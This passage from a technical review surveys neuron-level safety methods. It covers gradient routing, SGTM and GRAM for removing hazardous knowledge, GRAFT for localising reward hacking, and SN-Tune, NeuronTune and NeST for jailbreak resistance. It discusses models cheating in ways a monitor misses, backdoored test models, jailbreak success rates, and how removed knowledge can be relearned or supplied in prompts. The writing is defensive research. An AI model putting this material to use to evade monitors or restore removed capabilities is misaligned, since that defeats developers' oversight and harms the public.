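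| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

At first, the ablation hurt the model's predictions on ordinary text more than on biology. Its effect became selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text. Even then, the model was only somewhat worse at biology, with a loss increase of 0.182, or about 20% higher perplexity, compared with 3% for web text. The relearning test was also mild, using just two biology texts. The middle row is more encouraging because it shows that the model had become worse at predicting biology in general, not only the 20 words.

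### Rewards with few labels

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours that a model learns by trial and error. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid, where reaching either of two squares, Diamond or Ghost, ended the game. They wanted the agent to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but in most games the reward system could not distinguish between the two. The agent could see whether a square was under supervision, so it could learn to avoid Ghost under supervision but not otherwise.

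The researchers gave one agent an ordinary reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under supervision and +1 for finishing in any other way. It learned to avoid supervised Ghosts and to go to unsupervised ones when they were nearby. A second agent, trained only on games with known outcomes, did not learn the task.

For gradient routing, the researchers built an agent from two small networks, called experts, and a third network that set how much weight each expert got. When a supervised game ended at Diamond, they updated the Diamond expert but not the Ghost expert, and trained the third network to rely on the Diamond expert. They did the reverse for supervised games that ended at Ghost. Unsupervised games updated all three networks as usual. After training, they steered the agent by using the Diamond expert without the Ghost expert.

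This agent performed reasonably well even when only 1% of squares were under supervision. With 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. The reward never penalised the agent for anything it did unsupervised, so training did not encourage it to hide its behaviour. However, a 5 × 5 grid is much simpler than a language model, and the method worked only because the agent still behaved sensibly after losing one of its experts, which Cloud and colleagues warn will not be true in general.

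*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to language models that cheat during training. Such a model might score highly on a task without solving it, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can penalise cheating that an automatic monitor flags, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method, GRAFT, lets only a set of newly added parameters learn from flagged answers, with no penalty for the cheating. The researchers delete these parameters after training.

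Deleting them reduced or stopped the cheating, including some kinds the monitor could not detect, while the models kept their improvement on the intended task. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reports this for models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used simple monitors.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed two weaknesses of gradient routing, its general damage and the knowledge that leaks past the mask. They worked largely within Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer and sorts the training data into three groups:

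| Data | Units that take part | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as knowledge to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as knowledge to keep | All except the reserved ones | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle row trains the model to manage without the reserved units, so that setting them to zero at the end does less harm.

SGTM also changes what the mask applies to. In the earlier example, gradient routing set the gradients of two neurons' activations to zero. This stops the learning signal from passing through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts what the rest of the network learns. It also doesn't protect the neurons' output vectors, because the gradient for an output vector depends on what comes after the neuron. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. The reserved weights therefore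 get an undistorted signal, and the output vectors of the other neurons don't change.

#### When labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for Spanish, then deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With data filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few unlabelled stories. SGTM was much less sensitive to them. It also removed Spanish and preserved English better than the original gradient routing did, whatever share of the labels was missing.

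To measure how much got through, they worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same level:

leakage = equivalent number of tokens / unlabelled tokens seen

In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore 0.965 / 144, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was consistently lower in larger models. This trend is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny, so it is weak evidence about models a thousand times the size.

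They also tested absorption directly by turning the masks off. Spanish stories still produced much stronger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did, which means the model had started to separate the two kinds of story without the masks.

#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used real labels, which contain natural mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, a topic that made up 3.7% of the text. An existing classifier assigned each article a topic. An article on medicine may also contain biology, so they compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

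At the same level of general ability, the SGTM model did worse on biology than either filtered model. On neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. SGTM therefore preserved some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, while the model learned less biology from those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. The SGTM model's loss rose across biology text in general, not just on a few words it could no longer produce.

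Then came the relearning test. The researchers retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

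The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing SGTM took about two thirds of that amount of biology text, while undoing RMU took about a tenth. This is good evidence that SGTM had removed most of the knowledge, because a model that had never read the biology articles caught up at least as quickly. Some of the SGTM model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two made the same progress in the later stages of retraining.

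On Wikipedia, SGTM modestly reduced the model's general ability, to that of an ordinary model with 5–6% less training. Filtering improved general ability, because the filtered models spent the same amount of computation on non-biology text alone. SGTM's loss was larger on the bilingual stories, where its English was about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training with a 99% accurate filter.

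#### How good filters are

The case for SGTM depends on how inaccurate labels are in practice. One classifier for hazardous biology, which Shilov and colleagues cite from work by O'Brien and colleagues, catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive setting would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

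Filtering is improving too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and reports that this works at scale without perfect labels. If that holds up, it weakens the main argument for routing, but not the other argument, which is that filtering removes the knowledge for every user.

### One model with removable modules

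A vetted laboratory may need a model that understands viruses. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model for that laboratory. SGTM can provide two versions from one training run, one before the ablation and one after. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this idea with GRAM, a method they developed at AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic.

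GRAM adds several small groups of neurons, called modules, to every MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the main network and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the main network learns from it only some of the time, and researchers can choose how often. Letting the main network learn more makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in place after the module is removed. On general text, a random module is sometimes active as well, so that the main network learns to work with and without the modules.

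Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to compare results across subjects. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Removal never brings the ratio to zero, because much of any virology paper is ordinary English. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. GRAM with the deadline module removed had a ratio of 0.61, so the removal worked about as well as could be expected.

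The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When all the data was labelled, GRAM matched filtering on both the capabilities it kept and those it removed. When only half the data was labelled, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. In a relearning test with about half a million tokens, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while a method applied after training lost most of its effect.

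Four modules can be on or off independently, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each. For the five versions compared, filtering took five times as much training computation. GRAM took no more than an ordinary model, though its MLP layers had up to 10% more active parameters. A filtered model with a separate LoRA component for each subject did about as well as GRAM with one component active, but its performance fell when several were active together.

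Researchers can also multiply a module's output by a coefficient between 0 and 1. Raising the coefficient gradually restores the model's ability in the subject, up to the level of an ordinary model, and leaves general performance unchanged. This is much closer to selective control than anything researchers have achieved by scaling neurons they found after training, probably because training arranged the module's neurons for this purpose.

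Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and removal made a bigger difference in larger models. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an unexpectedly high result for the subject it kept, which they attribute to their settings. They measured only how well the models predict text. They also don't know what happens when a developer later trains such a model to follow instructions, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

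### Choosing between the two routes

| | After training | By design |
|---|---|---|
| When to decide | At any time | Before the main training begins |
| Labelled data | Usually a small collection | Labels throughout the training data, though not on every example |
| Cost | Small compared with training a model | About 5–6% of training computation for SGTM on Wikipedia, or extra parameters for GRAM |
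| Resistance to relearning | Usually poor | Close to that of a model that never saw the data |
| Largest models above | Existing open models of ordinary size | 5 billion parameters for GRAM, 254 million for SGTM |

Only removal after training can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, unless the developer trains the model again from the beginning. Some methods fall between removal after training and prevention by design. Shilov and colleagues mention one by Schoepf and colleagues that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. Another, GRAFT, applies routing to the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

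For a company that keeps its weights private, removing a capability after training may be good enough as one safeguard among several, even though it is the weaker method, because users can't retrain the model. Once the weights are published, anyone can try to retrain the capability into the model. Filtering or routing is then the better choice, and the company has to delete the reserved neurons from the published file rather than just switch them off. These methods slow relearning but don't make it impossible. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data than they used could partly teach even a filtered model what it never learned.

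With either route, a model that is good at biology may still be able to work out some of what its developers removed, because much of what it takes to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

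## Using neuron edits to make models safer

Removing dangerous knowledge is not always enough, so it also matters whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusal by fine-tuning large parts of the model. Several groups have looked for a small set of "safety neurons" responsible for much of this behavior, hoping to add or repair refusal by changing only those neurons.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

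One way to look for safety neurons is to compare a model before and after safety training and see which neurons behave differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, later revised as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the less harmful one.

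For every MLP neuron, they calculated

change score = √(average of (activation before − activation after)²)

The average covers all the tokens in a set of responses written by the earlier version of the model. Both versions process these same responses, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 before safety training and 1, 4 and −1 after it. The squared differences are 0, 4 and 1, so the score is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Squaring the differences keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out.

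A high score shows that training changed a neuron's activation, but the change may have affected something other than safety, such as the model's tone. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the top-ranked neurons by patching, which means copying activations from one model into another. For each token of an answer, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and recorded the selected neurons' activations. They then ran the earlier model on the same text, with the recorded activations in place of its own for those neurons, and generated the next token from it.

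They patched 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores meaning safer answers:

| Model | Before safety training | Before, with patching | After safety training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
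| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching restores over 90% of the safety performance. They seem to be comparing final scores, since Gemma's −12.6 is 93% of −13.6. The last column uses a stricter measure, the share of the improvement from safety training that patching restores. On three other sets of harmful prompts, that share ranged from 67% to 104%. Patching the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect, and patching the selected ones barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text.

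The selection was also stable, with the sets of safety neurons overlapping by more than 95% when the researchers repeated both stages of training with five random seeds. However, nobody would have found these neurons by reading descriptions of them, because the output vectors of the top ten in Llama 2 promoted food words, conjunctions, closing brackets and other things unrelated to safety.

The result depends partly on how Chen and colleagues trained the models. They used (IA)³, which left the original weights alone and learned a scaling factor for each MLP activation. Safety training could therefore work only through MLP neurons, whereas ordinary training can also change the attention blocks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the findings generalize. But the experiment shows that scaling neurons can make a model much safer, provided that training sets the scaling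 factors.

### Why safety may cost helpfulness

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, which researchers call the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues repeated their search after training models on seven sets of preferences covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. In Llama 2, training for safety and training for helpfulness changed mostly the same neurons, while the neurons changed by training for the other goals overlapped less with either group.

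The researchers then took the roughly 15,000 neurons that the safety and helpfulness lists shared, and copied their activations between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. The table shows the changes in the harm score, where an increase is bad, and in a helpfulness score, where an increase is good:

| Model | Helpful activations in the safe model | Safe activations in the helpful model |
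|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons. Their experiment supports the claim that the neurons are shared better than the claim that the activations must differ. The shared neurons make up about three quarters of the 20,000 safety neurons, so copying them carries over most of what each kind of training did, including its side effects. Neither model had been trained for both goals, and a third set of activations might serve both fairly well.

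### Training only the safety neurons

Patching requires running a second model that is already safe, which makes it impractical as a safeguard. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead find safety neurons in a single model and train only those. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77% of the safety neurons they found were in attention, where Chen and colleagues did not look.

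SN-Tune makes a model safer by fine-tuning only the neurons that matter for every request in a set of harmful requests. These neurons are chosen by estimating how much each one contributes to its layer's output, and they contain about 0.5% of the model's parameters. SN-Tune trains them on 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful question, and sets the gradients of all other weights to zero. One pass through the documents takes two to four minutes.

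Zhao and colleagues tested three chat models and three base models, which have had no chat or safety training. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 65.5% | 2.0% | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 70.8% | 4.5% | 58.6 | 59.5 |
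| Vicuna 13B, chat | 93.5% | 3.0% | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 98.8% | 5.3% | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 100.0% | 13.5% | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 100.0% | 13.8% | 68.4 | 69.2 |

Scores on science questions and school maths problems also held up or improved in almost every case. These are large effects from 50 documents, but a keyword check determined whether each attack succeeded, and it can misclassify evasive or incoherent answers.

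Changing less than 1% of a model's weights can still damage its other abilities. When the researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 for ten passes instead of one, attack success fell to zero, but so did its score on the general tests. Even with three passes and a learning rate ten times lower, the general score was 6.8, compared with 31.6 in the main experiment. The method therefore works only within a narrow range of settings, and finding that range requires testing general abilities as well as resistance to attacks.

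Safety neurons also differ between languages. The overlap between any two of English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese was typically below 30%. This may help explain why safety training in English protects a model less well in other languages, and it suggests that SN-Tune would need to train on refusals in each language.

### Keeping safety away from general-purpose neurons

Fine-tuning a safe model for an unrelated purpose can make it less safe, even if the new training data is harmless. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens because some safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model uses for all kinds of text. Training on a new task changes these neurons, so any safety behaviour that depends on them changes too.

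Their second method, RSN-Tune, is designed to avoid this. It runs the same search on Wikipedia text to find the foundation neurons, removes them from the list of safety neurons, and trains only the safety neurons that remain. This is meant to protect the edit from later training, whereas MathNeuro uses the same kind of subtraction to protect general abilities from an edit.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on school maths problems and then measured how many harmful requests succeeded:

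| | Llama 2 7B, chat | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before maths training | 0% | 36% |
| After maths training | 41% | 79% |
| SN-Tune, then maths training | 38% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune, then maths training | 26% | 41% |

Accuracy on the maths problems was about the same in the last three rows, so RSN-Tune did not work by blocking the new training. It prevented most of the damage in Mistral but only about a third in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues blame a shortage of safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. That fits the overlap between safety and helpfulness that Chen and colleagues found, and it limits how well this approach can work.

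### Learning the scaling coefficients

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a scaling coefficient for each of up to a few thousand MLP neurons. It chooses the neurons with integrated gradients, which estimate how each neuron affects the probability of a safe reply to a harmful question as its activation moves from its value on the question alone to its value when a jailbreak is added. A neuron scores highly if this change makes a safe reply more likely. To save computation, the method uses one example of each of three kinds of jailbreak. It finds "utility neurons" in a similar way, using good answers to harmless questions.

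The safety neurons start with coefficients above 1 and the utility neurons with coefficients below 1, which pushes the model towards caution. Training then looks for a better balance. In each round, it adjusts a copy of the coefficients on small sets of safety and utility examples, tests the copy on new examples, and updates the originals to reduce

λ × safety error + (1 − λ) × utility error

where λ sets how much safety counts. Results are refusal rates, so a higher figure is better for jailbreaks and worse for harmless requests:

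| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% → 91.6% | 1% → 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% → 49.7% | 2% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% → 53.1% | 3% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.0% → 65.0% | 2% → 4% |

Llama 3.1 still failed to refuse half of the jailbreaks, and its MMLU score fell from 64.4 to 60.9. Its text also became less varied and less fluent. CANS, the other method that gives each neuron its own coefficient, did better on harmful requests with a similar or smaller loss, but its tests did not include jailbreaks.

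Two control experiments on Llama 3.1 each left out one step of the method. Without the attribution step, the model refused only 8.5% of jailbreaks, fewer than before the edit, so the choice of neurons matters a great deal when training can change only their coefficients. Without the training step, the refusal rate rose to 93.7%, far higher than with the full method, but the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety, fell from 6.8 to 1.7 bits. The model was probably repeating itself. The classifier that counts refusals does not distinguish empty answers from sensible ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety unless the model can still write properly.

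Users can trade caution against usefulness by changing how many neurons the method scales. With 500 utility neurons, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of jailbreaks refused from 41.3% to 83.7%. It also made the model refuse harmless requests more often and write less informative text.

### Small shared updates

The strongest results come from *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It first runs harmful and harmless prompts through a model and records each neuron's highest activation on each prompt. It then trains a simple classifier for each layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and *NeST* selects the neurons whose weights are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

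They count the gate and the input of a SwiGLU unit as two separate neurons. NeST groups selected neurons that tend to respond to the same prompts, and every neuron in a group receives the same trained update:

new input weights = old input weights + group's update

Training neurons in groups greatly reduces the number of values to learn. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, training 100 neurons separately would require learning 409,600 values, while training them in five groups would require 20,480. After training, the researchers add the updates to the weights, so the model runs at its usual speed.

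The training data has 20,000 examples, half of them plain harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with helpful answers. It contains no jailbreaks, so the tests, which use 1,000 jailbreak prompts, check whether the model has learned something more general than the requests it saw. The table shows average attack success for ten text models on two collections of jailbreaks, with a second judge model for the first collection:

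| Method | Trained parameters | WildJailbreak | JailBreakV | WildJailbreak, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 million | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

NeST did almost as well as full fine-tuning while training about one parameter for every 17,700 that full fine-tuning trains. On four models that also accept images, it reduced the attack success rate from 55.3% to 1.1%. The comparison with LoRA is less clear, because Behrouzi and colleagues used the smallest possible version of LoRA to keep the number of trained parameters similar, and a larger version might have matched NeST.

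General ability fell somewhat, with average accuracy dropping from 61.2% to 60.3% on school maths, from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on a set of science questions. The researchers call these changes minor, but a drop of nearly five points on science questions is noticeable. They also report that the models refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but those prompts were ordinary reasoning questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder test.

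The same collection supplied the harmless prompts for choosing neurons. The classifier could therefore pick out neurons that respond to dangerous topics, or even to a style of question, as well as neurons involved in refusing. Behrouzi and colleagues did not compare NeST with the same training applied to random neurons, which matters because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to random attention heads could do about as well as edits to carefully chosen ones. NeST's results are good evidence that a very small update can make a model refuse jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that the update has to change these particular neurons.

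### Conflicting results for SN-Tune

In the main NeST test, SN-Tune made models slightly less safe on average, although Zhao and colleagues had found that it stopped nearly all attacks. It made three of the ten models safer and seven less safe. For example, attack success fell from 54.2% to 23.6% in Llama 3.2 3B but rose from 25.2% to 56.1% in Microsoft's Phi-4.

The two studies used different models, jailbreaks and ways of judging success. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. In the NeST tests, the same jailbreaks had a success rate against the unmodified models of 44.5% under one judge and 17.0% under the other. Under the second judge, SN-Tune reduced the success rate from 17.0% to 11.2%, which is still far from the near-total protection reported in the original paper. Training on fifty refusals may be enough to stop the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tried without teaching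 a model to recognise harmful requests disguised in other ways.

The four groups are also unlikely to be studying the same neurons. Chen and colleagues select neurons that safety training changed, Zhao and colleagues those that matter on every harmful request, Pan and colleagues those that make a safe reply more likely under attack, and Behrouzi and colleagues those that respond more to harmful prompts. A neuron that responds to explosives would meet the last criterion even if the model used it mainly for chemistry. "Safety neuron" therefore means whatever a particular search finds, so evidence about one group's neurons doesn't automatically apply to another's.

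### Neurons linked to false answers

Safety also includes not misleading the user. In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They trained a simple classifier to predict from neurons' contributions whether an answer was correct. The classifier made useful predictions using fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, even on kinds of question it had not seen.

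Scaling these neurons affected the models' general compliance as well as their factual accuracy. When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models were more likely to accept a false premise in a question, follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and carry out harmful instructions. Suppressing the neurons tended to have the opposite effect. The researchers call this behaviour over-compliance, and suggest that models hallucinate partly because they give the user an answer even when they don't have one.

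If that is right, one edit could make a model both more truthful and harder to misuse. But compliance also makes a model useful. Wu and colleagues found that completely suppressing such neurons greatly reduced a model's general capability.

### Steering and detection without training

All these methods need either training or labelled examples. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested how much editing a model's own neurons could improve its safety without training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions of them, and the words their outputs promoted.

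Researchers have used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors, which changed models' behaviour about as well as vectors and other tools trained for the purpose. Someone who notices a new problem could therefore try a neuron's vector immediately, without first collecting examples. Steering may still not be the best option, since prompting did better than most trained steering methods in *AxBench*.

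Neurons were less successful as detectors. They generally identified harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it makes sense to use labels when they are available. The two approaches also combine well. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. Its average accuracy in predicting whether the answer would be harmful was 79.4% on four sets of prompts that it had not been trained on. A developer could use the classifier to block harmful answers before the model writes them, but at that accuracy about one prediction in five would be wrong.

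### Finding hidden behaviours

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models that someone had fine-tuned to misbehave. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, as they did for the models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity. The test models had three kinds of flaw:

- a backdoor, set off by a particular trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely
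- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems to have nothing to do with that trait

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the researchers also built methods that find them from the weights. An auditor who only talks to a model may never type a backdoor's trigger, but the changes from training are in the weights even if nobody triggers the backdoor.

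The approach seems to work because fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already do. Shone and Dunlap found this in their test models, and Chen and colleagues concluded that safety neurons exist before safety training, which then uses them. A description of a neuron in the original model should therefore still be a good guide to its role in the fine-tuned one, but an auditor needs access to the original model. Researchers also planted these flaws on purpose. A flaw that emerges from ordinary training on millions of varied examples may be harder to see.

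### If a few neurons can make a model safe

The main objection to this work is that if a model's safety depends on a few neurons, someone who can change those neurons can also make the model less safe. There are three replies, and each applies only in some situations.

The first is to restrict access to the weights. Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for companies that run a model on their own computers and let users send only prompts, so users cannot access the neurons. To test whether persistent users could still get round the protection, the researchers ran a program that automatically varies jailbreaks and learns from the model's replies. In 20,000 attempts on Phi-4, the program succeeded about 156 times (0.78%) before NeST and about 6 times (0.03%) afterwards. It used its standard starting prompts, so the test provides little evidence about how NeST would perform against an attacker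 who prepares new ones.

This reply does not help with open models. Behrouzi and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can undo safety training whatever method the developer used, so the weakness is not specific to neuron edits. Knowing which neurons matter might still make that weakness easier to exploit.

Another option is to spread safety across more neurons, which made NeST more effective. Lowering its selection threshold from three standard deviations to two selected more neurons and reduced average attack success from 1.1% to 0.54%, while raising it to four increased attack success to 3.7%. Giving every selected neuron its own update, instead of one shared by each group, reduced the rate to 0.3% but required about 13 times as many trained parameters. These tests all used jailbreak prompts, so they don't show that spreading safety more widely makes a model harder to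 weaken by changing its weights.

Spreading safety across more neurons may also make it harder to protect from later training. RSN-Tune makes safety last longer by training fewer neurons, leaving out those that the model uses for everything. A developer who includes more neurons will probably include more of these shared ones, which ordinary fine-tuning may then disturb.

The third approach is to let fine-tuning weaken safety and then restore it. Behrouzi and colleagues tested this on ten models that other developers had adapted from their ten text models for uses such as medicine, finance and programming. The average attack success rate was 53.8%, up from 44.5% in the originals. They reused the neurons and groups they had found in each original model and retrained only the updates. This reduced the average to 0.8%, with no model above 1.6%. They give no scores for the specialised tasks,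 so it is unclear whether the medical model, for instance, was still as good at medicine.

The result also supports the idea that neurons keep their roles through fine-tuning, since the old selection still worked in the new models. This kind of repair takes little enough compute that a company hosting many adapted versions of one model could run it after every update. It doesn't protect against someone who removed the safety training on purpose, because that person has no reason to restore it.

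## Training only selected neurons to learn from less data

SN-Tune taught several models to refuse most harmful requests with just 50 documents, training only the neurons its search had selected. If choosing the right neurons generally let models learn from so little data, it would help wherever examples are scarce, as in small languages and specialised technical work. This is plausible because a model that already has most of what a task requires may need only a few examples to adapt, and training fewer weights leaves less room to memorise accidental details of those examples. But training other neurons, or ordinary fine-tuning, might also have worked with 50 documents.

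### Fewer examples, fewer weights or less computation

Papers call this kind of training efficient, which can mean that it needs fewer examples, changes fewer weights or uses less computation. A method can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a method that trains 0.1% of a model's weights may still need 10,000 examples, and may take as long to run as full fine-tuning, which trains every weight.

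The saving in computation is the easiest to overestimate. A training step has three parts that take roughly the same amount of computation: running the model on the examples, passing gradients back through the layers, and calculating the gradient for each weight. Freezing most of the weights avoids only the last part, so it saves about a third at best. Some methods save less than that. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, for example, calculates the gradients for all the weights and then sets most of them to zero. In one comparison in *NeuroAda* (2025), training with this kind of mask handled 1.1 examples per second, fewer than the paper's own method. Finding the neurons also takes computation, which papers often leave out of the total.

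### How to measure data efficiency

*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines a task's data efficiency by how many labelled examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance. To measure it, researchers have to train the model on several amounts of data and plot its scores against the amount of data. The area under this curve summarizes how early the model learns.

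The same curves can show whether choosing neurons saves examples. These scores are invented:

| Examples | Selected neurons | Random neurons | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 49% | 42% | 36% |
| 300 | 56% | 56% | 50% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 59% | 60% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 61% | 61% | 66% | 68% |

Training the selected neurons reaches 50% with 100 examples, while LoRA needs 300. The advantage disappears at 1,000 examples, and LoRA does better at 3,000. A study that tested only one dataset size could therefore have found either method better, or no difference. Training random neurons works almost as well as training the selected ones at every size, so the saving here comes from training few weights, and selecting the neurons adds little.

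A comparison at a single training-set size can still suggest that one method needs less data. If one method beats another with 1,000 examples and its scores rise steadily with more data, it would have matched the other with fewer than 1,000. This reasoning fails if the other method had poor settings, which is common. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA when both used learning rates from earlier papers. After the researchers tuned both rates in the same way, the two methods did equally well on one of the two kinds of model tested.

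A fair count of the data a method uses also includes the labelled examples that researchers use to find the neurons and choose the settings. MathNeuro can select weights with a single maths problem, but this doesn't show how many problems are needed to train them.

### Constructive Circuit Amplification

Prakash, Ren and colleagues at Apple tried to improve a model's mathematical reasoning by training only the attention heads and MLP neurons that favour correct solutions (*Constructive Circuit Amplification*, 2025, published at ICLR 2026). Their method, CCA, builds on the observation that a model often gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on another, so it must be able to solve the problem but sometimes makes a mistake in its reasoning.

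#### Finding the wrong turn

For each training problem, the model first writes a solution by always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then sample other solutions at random until they have a pair, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer.

They then look for the pivotal token, where the two solutions diverge in a meaningful way. The simplest rule is to take the first token that differs, but this difference may be harmless. In one pair, one solution had a comma where the other had a full stop, and the model could still reach the right answer after either.

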